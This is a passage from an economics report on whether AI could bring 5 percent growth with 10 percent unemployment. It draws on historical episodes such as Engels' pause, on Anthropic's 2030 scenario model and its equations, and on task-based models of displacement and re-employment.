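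Irish GDP is also a poor measure of what people in Ireland produce. In 2015 it rose by almost 25 percent, mostly because multinationals moved patents and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries. A country where a few AI companies book their profits could report a similar surge with hardly any change in employment.

No single technology caused both the growth and the rise in unemployment in any of these cases. The closest precedents for that are episodes with less dramatic national growth and unemployment figures.

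### Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution is the best-known case of a new technology raising output while most workers gained little. Friedrich Engels described it in *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the period "Engels' pause" after him. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) later applied the idea to the modern United States.

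Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with the real wage, meaning pay after allowing for prices. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 percent and the real wage by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent, so workers eventually caught up. Shorter periods show when the gap opened:

| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in the real wage |
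|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 percent | 0.39 percent |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 percent | 0.00 percent |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 percent | 0.86 percent |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 percent | 1.61 percent |

For about 30 years, the average worker gained nothing from rising productivity. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. The share going to owners of capital rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent, and their yearly return rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent.

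Allen explains the pause with a model in which output depends on effective labour, capital and land:

output = f(A × L, K, T)

Here L is the number of workers, K is capital such as buildings and machines, T is land, and A measures how much technology adds to each worker's effort. A rise in A has the same effect on production as more workers. If capital does not grow as fast, it becomes scarce, and its owners can earn more from it. Allen assumes that firms cannot easily use labour in place of capital, so the owners' share of income rises and wages stagnate.

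The owners save part of their higher profits and invest it. Eventually there is enough capital for the new methods, and wages begin to rise with productivity. In Allen's account, this happened around the middle of the nineteenth century.

He then ran the model with productivity growing only at its pre-industrial rate, and found no economic growth and no increase in inequality. With modern productivity growth but no population growth, wages rose almost as fast as output, because the country did not have to equip as many new workers. So the pause required both new technology and a growing population. The American labour force is barely growing now, which makes a repeat less likely, although a large enough jump in A could make capital scarce even without population growth.

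The economic historian Gregory Clark has made the main challenge to these figures. He estimated that wages grew faster than in Allen's data and that output grew more slowly. If he is right, manual workers gained more than the average person, and the pause Engels described did not happen. Much of the disagreement about wages is over how to measure prices. Allen accepts some of Clark's price data but argues that Clark's other changes made the price index worse, and that an index combining the best parts of Clark's and the older one is much closer to the older one. He also says that wage growth pauses even with Clark's index, though less income shifts away from workers.

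The output data are also uncertain. The estimates cover only five years between 1760 and 1860, and Allen filled in the rest. People may also have worked more days a year, in which case part of the rise in output per worker came from longer work and not from better machines. Other historians attribute the weak wages to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the main trends without any of these, which shows that they were not necessary, but they could still have made the pause worse.

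Engels' pause supports Amodei's warning about inequality better than his warning about unemployment. Allen's model shows the new technology's effect on wages, and he has no unemployment rate to compare it with. Some trades did collapse, most famously handloom weaving after the power loom arrived, but the national figures cover people who had work and did not share in the gains. Growth was also slower than in Amodei's scenario. Even in the fastest of the four periods, output per worker rose by about 1.1 percent a year, while the milder version of his scenario would require 6.4 percent a year over five years.

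### The jobless recoveries

American economists began to talk of jobless recoveries after the recession of 1990–91. Output grew by 3.5 percent in 1992, yet unemployment averaged 7.5 percent, up from 6.8 percent the year before. Employment rose by about 770,000, but the labour force grew by nearly 1.8 million. Unemployment fell to 6.9 percent in 1993.

The recovery from the 2001 recession was weaker. Output grew by 1.7 percent in 2002 and 2.8 percent in 2003, while unemployment rose from 4.7 percent in 2001 to 6.0 percent in 2003. Employers were still cutting jobs in the middle of 2003, more than a year and a half after the recession ended.

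Computers were spreading through offices and factories in both periods, which makes automation a plausible cause. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argue that firms used the recessions to cut routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, and did not bring them back. Many such jobs had returned in earlier recoveries. Productivity also grew faster in the 2000s than in any decade since the 1960s, which is consistent with automation.

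Evidence from other countries suggests that computers were not the main cause of the slow return of jobs. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied recoveries in 17 developed countries and found that industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, had not recently been slower to regain jobs. If computers were mainly responsible, the same pattern should have appeared wherever firms used them. Ball and colleagues' finding that Okun's law held through these recoveries also suggests that slow growth was the main cause, and competition from imports may explain some of the factory jobs lost after 2001.

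The years between the two recessions are also hard to reconcile with a simple account in which automation raises unemployment. Businesses were rapidly buying computers and connecting to the internet in the late 1990s. Output grew by about 4.5 percent in both 1997 and 1998, and unemployment fell to 4.5 percent. Automation may have affected which workers permanently lost their jobs in a recession but had much less effect on how many people were unemployed a few years later.

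The 1992 case is the more useful of the two for Amodei's scenario because output grew at a respectable rate while unemployment rose. But growth was 3.5 percent and unemployment 7.5 percent, both well below his figures of 5 and 10 percent, and unemployment stopped rising within about a year.

### From farm work to knowledge work

Machines replaced people on a larger scale in farming. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 10.1 million Americans worked in farming in 1935, or 24 percent of everyone with a job. By 1998 the number had fallen to 3.4 million, less than 3 percent. Total employment tripled over the same period, and unemployment in 1998 was 4.5 percent.

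Farm employment fell slowly enough for much of the adjustment to happen between generations, as farmers' children took other work. Even from 1947 to 1970, when it fell from 7.9 million to 3.5 million, the country lost about 190,000 farm jobs a year, or 0.3 percent of national employment. Amodei's milder scenario, if spread over five years, would remove 1.3 percent of all jobs a year, even after counting any new jobs that AI created.

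People leaving farms could go into factories and then, increasingly, offices. Earlier machines did little of the thinking, writing and judging in office work. Computers took over calculation and filing, but people still decided what to calculate and how to use the results. AI is now taking over some of those decisions, so the jobs that absorbed displaced workers in the past may be among the ones that shrink. Past episodes don't show how many new kinds of work would appear in that case, or whether people would be better at them than machines.

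It is hard to judge from history how quickly AI will affect the economy. Inventors developed mechanical spinning, coke smelting and the steam engine in the eighteenth century, but Allen finds that the industries using them became large enough to affect the national economy only after 1800. Firms had to build mills and move workers to them. A company that already uses computers can start using an AI model in an afternoon, though reorganising its work around the model takes longer.

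Spain and Ireland are a better guide to how long high unemployment might last. Ireland's rate took eleven years to fall from 16.8 percent to just below 10, with growth averaging 6 percent. Spain, which had a recession during its recovery, took from 1985 to 2005. Displaced office workers would have more schooling than many of the workers who lost industrial jobs in those countries, and might find new work sooner, but they would also be competing with many others who had the same skills.

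## The Anthropic Institute's model of growth and unemployment to 2030

Amodei's scenario has no close precedent, so economists have to examine it with a model. His company, Anthropic, has built one. The Anthropic Institute, a research group led by the company's co-founder Jack Clark, published it in September 2026 with an interactive version in which anyone can change the assumptions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) follow the American economy to the start of 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change, without assigning probabilities to the three paths.

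None of the model's three scenarios matches Amodei's combination of 5 percent GDP growth and 10 percent unemployment. One has 5.4 percent growth with 4.6 percent unemployment, and another has growth above 15 percent with 11.9 percent unemployment. The model's equations can produce roughly Amodei's combination, but only if capital is scarce, wages adjust slowly and displaced workers take about a year to find other work.

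### Tasks and the five inputs

Korinek and colleagues start from the tasks that make up each job. AI can automate or augment tasks, and it can also create new ones. In Anthropic's example, a nurse might have to check how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

The model divides workers into two groups. Knowledge workers hold management, professional, sales and office jobs and make up 62.4 percent of employment. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, makes up the other 37.6 percent. In the model, AI affects only the knowledge workers' tasks.

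The interactive version asks for five inputs:

| Input | What it measures | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (m) | Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption (d) | How often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Autonomy (ψ) | Share of AI's work that is automation, the rest being augmentation | As in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
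| Productivity (a) | Gain each time AI does or helps with a task, in logarithms | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Adjustment (μ) | How effective a job search is outside a worker's old group of occupations, compared with inside it | As in 2030 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A productivity gain of 0.45 means a worker gets 57 percent more done on the task, or the task costs 36 percent less. In the extreme scenario the gain is 0.80, which more than doubles productivity.

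The starting value for capabilities comes from records of how people use Claude at work. Adoption is harder to measure. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, but those firms use it for only a few of their tasks, so Korinek and colleagues set the starting value for adoption at 10 percent. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

In the model, capabilities and adoption affect the results only through their product, the share of all tasks that people or firms do with AI, so slow adoption can completely offset fast progress in capabilities. That share was 1.4 percent in mid-2026, and in the model it reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent by 2030. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Clark predicts that AI will improve very fast but spread more slowly than people think.

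### How automated tasks raise output

The economy's output combines all the tasks:

Y = [Σ ω_i^(1/σ) × y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, y_i is the amount of task i done, ω_i is that task's share of spending before AI, and Σ sums over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which makes tasks poor substitutes for one another. An architect who can draw plans in seconds still needs bricklayers, so the tasks AI does not speed up limit total output.

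AI's direct effect is on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it:

Δ ln TFP ≈ s_L × m × d × a

Here s_L is the labour share, which is 0.6 before AI, and Δ ln is the log difference between the economy with AI and the same economy without it. For small differences, this is close to the percentage difference. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

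GDP rises by much more than that, 8.3 percent, because automation also attracts investment. When software takes over a task, a firm needs more computers for it, and the person who used to do it can work elsewhere. The equation for output per worker shows the effect:

Δ ln(Y/L) ≈ m d a + (1 − ρ) ψ m d − (1 − σ) ψ m d a − σ (s_K/s_L) Δ ln r

L is the number of workers, and ρ is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates (0.5, 0.25 and 0 in the three scenarios). s_K is the capital share, 0.4, and r is the yearly cost of renting capital. In the substantial scenario, the four terms are 5.4, 6.8, −2.0 and −1.5 percent, which add up to about 8.6 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the exact solution.

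The largest term, 6.8 percent, is the output from capital taking over people's tasks. The two negative terms reflect the bottleneck in the tasks that people still do and the rising cost of capital. How much that cost rises depends on how easily the economy can add machines:

Δ ln K = ε × Δ ln r

K is the capital stock and ε is the elasticity of capital supply. Korinek and colleagues use 3, so a 1 percent rise in the rental cost brings forth about 3 percent more capital. Wages depend on this too:

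Δ ln w ≈ m d a − (s_K/s_L) Δ ln r

The average wage, w, rises by the full productivity gain if capital stays cheap, and by less if capital becomes scarce. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is 2.1 percent higher than without AI if the elasticity is 3, but 1.6 percent lower if it is 1.

AI also speeds up research, but in the model this hardly matters by 2030. The share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed path, so a larger economy spends more on research, but new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been.

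### How demand for knowledge workers falls

People who leave knowledge work have to go to the other occupations. The rise in employment there, once everyone has moved, is approximately:

ℓ ≈ (1 − ρ) ψ m d + (1 − σ)(1 − ψ) m d a

The first term counts the tasks that go to machines, minus the new tasks that go to people. The second term covers augmentation, which also reduces knowledge jobs here. If AI helps lawyers review contracts faster, the price falls and clients order more reviews. But with σ at 0.5, the extra orders take up only half the time saved, so law firms need fewer lawyers.

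The exact solution to the equation requires employment in other occupations to grow by about 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 39 percent in the extreme one. About 3 percent of the labour force would have to change occupation in the substantial scenario and 14 percent in the extreme one.

Employers could keep some knowledge workers if those workers' pay fell, but Korinek and colleagues assume that pay adjusts slowly. They assume that half the gap between actual pay and the pay at which everyone would keep a job remains after a year (ξ = 0.5). In the meantime, firms do not replace everyone who quits, and they lay off the rest of the workers they no longer want.

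### How displaced workers look for other jobs

The search for new work proceeds month by month. The total search effort aimed at other occupations is:

S = U_other + μ × U_know

U_other is the number of unemployed people who come from those occupations, and U_know is the number who come from knowledge work. A former software engineer who looks for work as an electrician counts for only a fraction μ of an unemployed electrician. The number of hires, H, depends on this effort and on v, the number of job openings:

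H = χ S v / (S^ι + v^ι)^(1/ι)

The constants χ = 0.76 and ι = 1.27 set how quickly employers and job seekers find each other. A former knowledge worker's monthly chance of moving to another occupation is μ × H/S. Since H/S is at most 0.76, that chance never exceeds 3 percent in the extreme scenario, even if openings are plentiful. Next month's unemployment is this month's plus quits and layoffs, minus hires.

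In American data for 2010 to 2019, one in seven unemployed people who found a job moved between the two groups, which gives the modest scenario's μ of 0.17. The lower values are assumptions, but some evidence supports them. Of the sales and office workers who found a new job, 28 percent left knowledge work, compared with only 10 percent of managers and professionals. A search that normally takes three months would take about six at a μ of 0.08 and about thirteen at 0.04, according to the conversion that Korinek and colleagues use for survey answers.

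### Results for the three scenarios

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
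| Average wage compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge workers' wages compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The GDP and unemployment figures in news coverage match the report. The report's growth rates are logarithmic, so 15.4 percent is equivalent to ordinary percentage growth of 16.6 percent, and 5.4 percent to 5.5 percent. NPR reported that nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI in the extreme scenario. That is consistent with the report's 21.5 percent fall in knowledge employment, since knowledge workers are about three-fifths of the workforce.

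In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than it did in any year of the 1990s technology boom, but unemployment rises by less than one percentage point. The rise is small because most workers who lose a place in knowledge work find other jobs. In Anthropic's breakdown, 25 of every 1,000 workers lose such a place by 2030, but 18 of them already have jobs in other occupations by then and 7 still need to move to one.

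In the extreme scenario, AI displaces workers faster than employers hire them. Workers' total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because they receive a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Capital income is 81 percent higher. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore knowledge workers' lost income, but Korinek and colleagues point out that no society has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology. Gizmodo was sarcastic about the idea that sharing the gains would be the only remaining challenge, given how badly societies have shared wealth in the past.

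Mediafax's Romanian report *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* noted that Amodei's older warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment comes close to the extreme scenario. But neither the 10 percent growth he once imagined alongside 20 percent unemployment nor the 5 percent growth he mentioned at Davos fits that scenario.

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the small effects of AI on jobs so far are compatible with any of them. Anton Korinek, the report's lead author, told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI was improving and spreading (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

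### What could give 5 and 10 percent together

Korinek and colleagues' equations show what Amodei's combination of 5 percent GDP growth and 10 percent unemployment would require, although the researchers did not look for it. They reran the substantial scenario with very rigid wages (ξ of 0.9), and unemployment rose only from 4.6 to 5.2 percent. In another run, they kept the substantial scenario's capabilities, adoption and productivity, but used the extreme scenario's values for automation, new tasks and re-employment, and made capital scarce (ε of 1). GDP in 2030 was then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but they give no unemployment rate.

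The figures marked "about" in the next table are inferred by approximately solving the published equations, with job search in half-yearly steps. They could be wrong by a percentage point or so.

| Assumptions | Growth in the year to 2030 | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial scenario, as published | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Substantial scenario, but no displaced worker changes occupation and knowledge workers' pay does not respond to the layoffs | about 3% | about 10% |
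| The run with 7.2 percent higher GDP | about 5% | about 5.5% |
| Extreme scenario with the substantial scenario's productivity gain | about 11% | about 12% |
| AI does 20 percent of tasks, with scarce capital, rigid wages and slow re-employment | about 5% | about 10% |
| Extreme scenario, as published | 15.4% | 11.9% |

Slower re-employment alone cannot produce 5 percent GDP growth with 10 percent unemployment. In the substantial scenario, only about 3 percent of the labour force has to change occupation, so unemployment would stay below 7 percent if those people were the only extra unemployed. Unemployment reaches 10 percent only if knowledge workers' pay also does not adjust. Other occupations are then so short of staff that output suffers, and GDP is only about 2.5 percent higher than without AI.

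Smaller productivity gains do not solve the problem either. In the extreme scenario, cutting the gain from 0.80 to 0.45 hardly changes the number of people who lose their jobs, because AI still takes over the same tasks. But growth stays in double digits, because automation still brings in new capital. With a much smaller gain, firms would find it cheaper to give the tasks back to people as wages fell and capital became more expensive.

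The combination in the fifth row comes closest to Amodei's scenario. AI does 20 percent of all tasks by 2030, for example because it can do 40 percent of them and firms use it half the time. Ninety percent of that work is automation, no new tasks appear, and each task gains 0.45 in productivity. Re-employment is as slow as in the extreme scenario, ε is 1, and ξ is 0.9.

In this case, firms replace many workers, but capital is too scarce for the economy to add machines fast enough to get the full benefit, so GDP is only about 9 percent higher than without AI. Because wages are rigid, the fall in demand for knowledge workers leads more to layoffs than to pay cuts. Unemployment is still rising in 2030, as in the demanding reading of Amodei's remark. Growth reaches 5 percent only in the final year, after averaging a little over 4 percent since mid-2026.

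In such an economy, the labour share would fall to about 47 percent, and workers' total pay would be roughly 15 percent lower than without AI. In the published extreme scenario, total pay hardly changes. Amodei said at Davos that there would be enough money to help people. That remains true here, but much more of it would have to come from the owners of capital.

Every value in the combination lies within the range that Korinek and colleagues try somewhere in their report, and evidence supports some of them. Employers usually reset pay only about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests a ξ close to 0.9 for people who keep their jobs, but pay for new hires is much more flexible. An ε of 3 is higher than five years of saving at past rates would imply. It was chosen because AI runs mostly on computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build within a year or two. A shortage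 of chips or electricity would make a lower value more realistic.

Still, 5 percent growth with 10 percent unemployment is possible in only a small part of the model's range. Several assumptions have to be pessimistic for workers at the same time, and AI has to spread faster than in the substantial scenario. Growth exceeds 5 percent if capital is plentiful, and unemployment stays well below 10 percent if wages adjust or people change occupation more easily.

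### Whether exposed occupations would shrink

The link between AI and job loss depends heavily on one disputed number. Anthropic says some economists who reviewed a draft of the report questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink, and thought they might grow. Amodei was discussing this possibility, known as the Jevons paradox, by May 2026.

In the equations, augmentation raises demand for knowledge workers if σ is above 1, because the term (1 − σ) is then negative. This is the case where customers respond to lower prices by buying much more. Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above it. If σ is above 1, automation would still remove jobs, but if most AI use were augmentation, employment in law or programming could increase, and both the substantial and extreme scenarios would overstate unemployment.

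The division into two groups is also crude. Anthropic suggests that displaced coders might become electricians or nurses, but the report classifies registered nurses, as healthcare practitioners, among knowledge workers. A coder who became a nurse would therefore stay in the same group. Moves like this could make re-employment easier than the model implies, though training for a licensed profession takes years.

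In the model, anyone who moves to a new group immediately earns its full wage. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and those who change occupation lose the most. The model therefore understates the losses of displaced workers who find new jobs. It may overstate the official unemployment rate, because its labour force is fixed and everyone without a job keeps looking. If a third of the extra unemployed gave up searching, the unemployment rate in the extreme scenario would fall from 11.9 percent to about 9.5 percent.

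### Missing recessions, robots and faster research

The model calculates GDP entirely from what the economy can produce. In *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Nolan (2026) objects that people who lose their income would normally spend less, which would hurt other businesses. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas argues that this could push growth towards the low end of forecasts, but that output would fall only under extreme assumptions. Weak spending could raise unemployment towards 10 percent with less automation, but it would also make 5 percent growth harder to reach.

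Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They also leave out business cycles, financial crises, policy responses and catastrophic risks. Reviewers asked them to say clearly that the model excludes demand from building data centres. That construction could help explain fast growth in the next few years even if AI had barely changed how people work.

The model also leaves out robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Other occupations can absorb displaced knowledge workers only because AI does not affect those occupations. Wages there rise by a third in the extreme scenario, which would give employers a strong reason to buy robots. If capable robots arrived before 2030, output would grow faster, but displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

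More than one reviewer thought that AI could accelerate research far more than the model allows. In the model, discoveries make people's work more productive but do not improve AI, which gets better only as much as the user assumes at the start. Peter McCrory, a co-author, accepts that AI that automated innovation could in theory lead to runaway growth, but Fortune (2026) reported that he did not expect it to come as soon or be as large as Amodei has forecast.

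Other models produce faster growth from similar amounts of automation. The research group Epoch AI found that growth in its model, GATE, could exceed 20 percent once AI had automated 30 percent of tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 27 percent of tasks and growth is 15.4 percent. One reason may be that tasks are slightly easier to substitute for one another in GATE, which uses an elasticity of about 0.6 instead of 0.5. If growth responds this strongly to automation, an economy with enough automation to cause 10 percent unemployment would probably grow much faster than 5 percent.

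### Doubts about double-digit growth

Some economists think the extreme scenario is too extreme to be useful. Some reviewers told Anthropic it was better read as a thought experiment, while others felt the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, has since written an essay with Alex Imas arguing against forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. Amodei has made such forecasts. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists him as saying that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year.

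According to Nolan, Moll thinks an AI growth explosion would require five things. Automation would have to spread much faster than it ever has, and AI would have to improve itself through automated research. People would have to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap, and total demand would have to be large enough to absorb the new output. Finally, the world would have to avoid a major AI-related cyber incident that destroyed trust and investment. Moll suspects that people in the AI industry expect explosive growth because they generalise from their own sector, as Amodei arguably did when he called coding a microcosm of what was coming.

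Moll has bet money on his view. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked 240,000 dollars in August 2026 that American real GDP per person would not grow by 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Three others, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked 60,000 dollars that it would. If the winners take the losers' stakes, the bet favours the second group when the chance of such growth is above one in five. That group would win by 2030 under the extreme scenario.

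These objections don't weaken the case for 5 percent growth, but they do weaken the case for 10 percent unemployment. Only one of the three published scenarios has unemployment that high, and Moll considers it implausible.

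## Economic models of whether displaced workers find new jobs

Many economists doubt forecasts of mass unemployment because cheaper production creates demand. When a machine lowers the price of something, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and someone has to do the extra work. If displaced workers always got that work quickly, AI could bring 5 percent growth but not 10 percent unemployment. Models of AI and jobs differ on how much work would appear, how fast people would move into it and what it would pay.

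### Amodei on the Jevons paradox

The nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. In April 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, applied the idea to workers. He argues that AI makes professional work cheaper, which expands the market for it and increases the number of jobs. He calls this the "Jevons employment effect" (Fortune, 2026).

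Amodei took up the argument on 5 May 2026, when he appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. He credited Slok and the economist Alex Imas, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If AI automates 90 percent of a job, Amodei said, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that tenth expands to fill the day, making people about ten times as productive. He also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. In his January essay, Amodei had called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", as Fortune noted, and warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people.

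He soon qualified the optimism, saying that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that an economy under unusual strain might suffer a "big disruption". He also said companies could either do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which takes creativity.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* that, when asked about unemployment of 20 to 30 percent, neither man was as definite as Amodei had been in 2025. Dimon trusted capitalism to recreate jobs, but said nobody knew how quickly AI would spread. Amodei complained that people on Twitter clip only the most salacious part of what he says. His May remarks are consistent with what he said at Davos, but they make high unemployment depend more clearly on speed.

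### A service that needs 90 percent less labour

Suppose AI cuts the labour in a service by 90 percent and the price falls by 90 percent too. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Sales grow by a factor of 10^e, and each sale takes a tenth of the labour, so:

employment after ÷ employment before = 10^e ÷ 10 = 10^(e−1)

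| e | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | Falls by 68 percent |
| 1 | 10 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 3.2 times as high |

For everyone to keep their job, as in Amodei's example, customers have to buy ten times as much. The calculation assumes that wages, incomes and quality stay the same, competition makes firms pass all the savings on to customers, and e is constant over a very large fall in price. It also assumes that labour is the only cost and AI is free.

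The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If labour makes up 60 percent of the price and other costs don't change, the price falls by only 54 percent. With e at 1.5, sales then rise to 3.2 times their old level and employment falls by 68 percent, the same loss as in the first row. Keeping everyone employed would require an e of about 3.

The elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. Bessen (2018) found that as machines improved, employment in the American textile, steel and car industries rose for decades and then fell. When cloth was expensive, a lower price let people buy many more clothes, but eventually most people had enough. Amodei's argument works best for services that many people want but can't yet afford, which may include legal advice and custom software.

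Even if e is 0.5, employment in the whole country may not fall. Customers who used to spend 100 dollars on the service now spend 32 and have 68 left. If they spend all of it in other industries that hire at the same pay, those industries need as many new workers as the service has lost. But the new jobs may be in other occupations, so displaced workers may still face the problem of moving between them.

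### The last tenth of a job

Amodei's tenfold gain also depends on which tasks are left. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains this with a model from Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because in this model one bad task can ruin the whole product. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. The qualities multiply:

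output before AI = (a × h/n)^n

output after AI takes over k tasks = θ^k × (a × h/(n−k))^(n−k)

Here θ is the quality of AI's work. If a job has ten tasks and AI does nine of them as well as the worker did, the worker can spend ten times as many hours on the tenth, and output rises tenfold, as Amodei said. Output would rise even if AI did each of the nine tasks 22 percent worse than the worker.

But this assumes that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends ten hours on a client's strategy instead of one rarely gives advice ten times as good. Once extra hours stop improving the advice, the firm has to find more clients or employ fewer lawyers.

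Imas points to the number of tasks in a job. If an employer automates one of twenty tasks, it still has to pay a worker, but automating the last one saves the whole salary. He therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, although AI can already help with many more of a consultant's tasks. A commenter on his essay concluded that as AI takes over parts of a job, the worker may become more and more valuable until the job suddenly disappears.

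Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between technology that takes over a whole job and technology that takes over only some of its tasks. Automatic switching took over the whole job of a telephone operator, and demand for operators collapsed. A tool that files expense reports for academic economists frees time for their other tasks and may even increase demand for economists.

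Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping. The remaining work requires more expertise, so pay may rise while fewer people qualify. Amodei's remark could therefore be right about the people who keep a job even if it is wrong about how many do.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

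Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, extend the argument from single jobs to the whole economy. They start from total pay, which equals national output multiplied by the labour share, and distinguish three effects of technology on it:

- The displacement effect: machines take over tasks from people, which lowers the labour share.
- The productivity effect: cheaper production raises output, which increases demand for people in the tasks that remain.
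- The reinstatement effect: new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which raises the labour share.

Automation always displaces workers and usually raises productivity. Whether total pay rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. New tasks always increase demand for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about half of American job growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed.

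They also measured the effects for the United States. The figures are in percentage points of yearly growth in total private-sector pay per head of population and exclude two small effects.

| | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth in total pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |

In the first period, new tasks almost exactly made up for displacement. In the second, they made up for only half of it, and productivity grew more slowly.

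These estimates are indirect. After adjusting for the prices of labour and capital, Acemoglu and Restrepo count a fall in an industry's labour share as displacement and a rise as new tasks. If the share fell because employers gained bargaining power for reasons unrelated to automation, they would still count the fall as automation. In a later survey, Restrepo found wide qualitative support for displacement effects, but this does not confirm the exact figures.

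### Automation that barely beats the workers it replaces

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are only slightly cheaper or better than the people they replace. They give automated customer service as an example. Such technologies threaten employment more than highly productive ones, because they displace just as many people but add little to output.

The gain in productivity is proportional to the amount firms save. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of all paid work in an economy where workers receive 60 percent of income. If AI costs 5 percent less than the workers, productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.3 percent. If it costs half as much as the workers, productivity rises by 3 percent, although the same number of people lose their work.

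American output grows by about 2 percent a year, so AI would have to add another 3 points to reach 5 percent. Firms would have to automate a tenth of all paid work every year if automation cut the cost of that work by 50 percent, or all of it within a year if the saving were only 5 percent. In either case, investment in new machines would add some growth, and unemployment among displaced workers would subtract some.

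So-so automation could therefore lead to 10 percent unemployment, but probably not to 5 percent growth too. Much cheaper AI could produce that growth, but it would also leave customers with more money to spend on things that people still make. Unemployment would then be high only if something kept displaced workers from getting jobs making those things.

### The race between automation and capital

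Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens as AI approaches the ability to do every task. Anton Korinek later led the work on the Anthropic Institute's model, and the two models combine tasks in the same way. Here AI can do every task below a certain level of complexity. If Φ is the share of tasks it can do, output is:

Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

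K is capital, L is the number of workers, A is general productivity and σ is again 0.5. When Φ rises, firms spread their capital over more tasks, so capital becomes scarcer. Workers crowd into fewer tasks, so labour becomes less scarce. Workers earn more than a unit of capital only as long as:

K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

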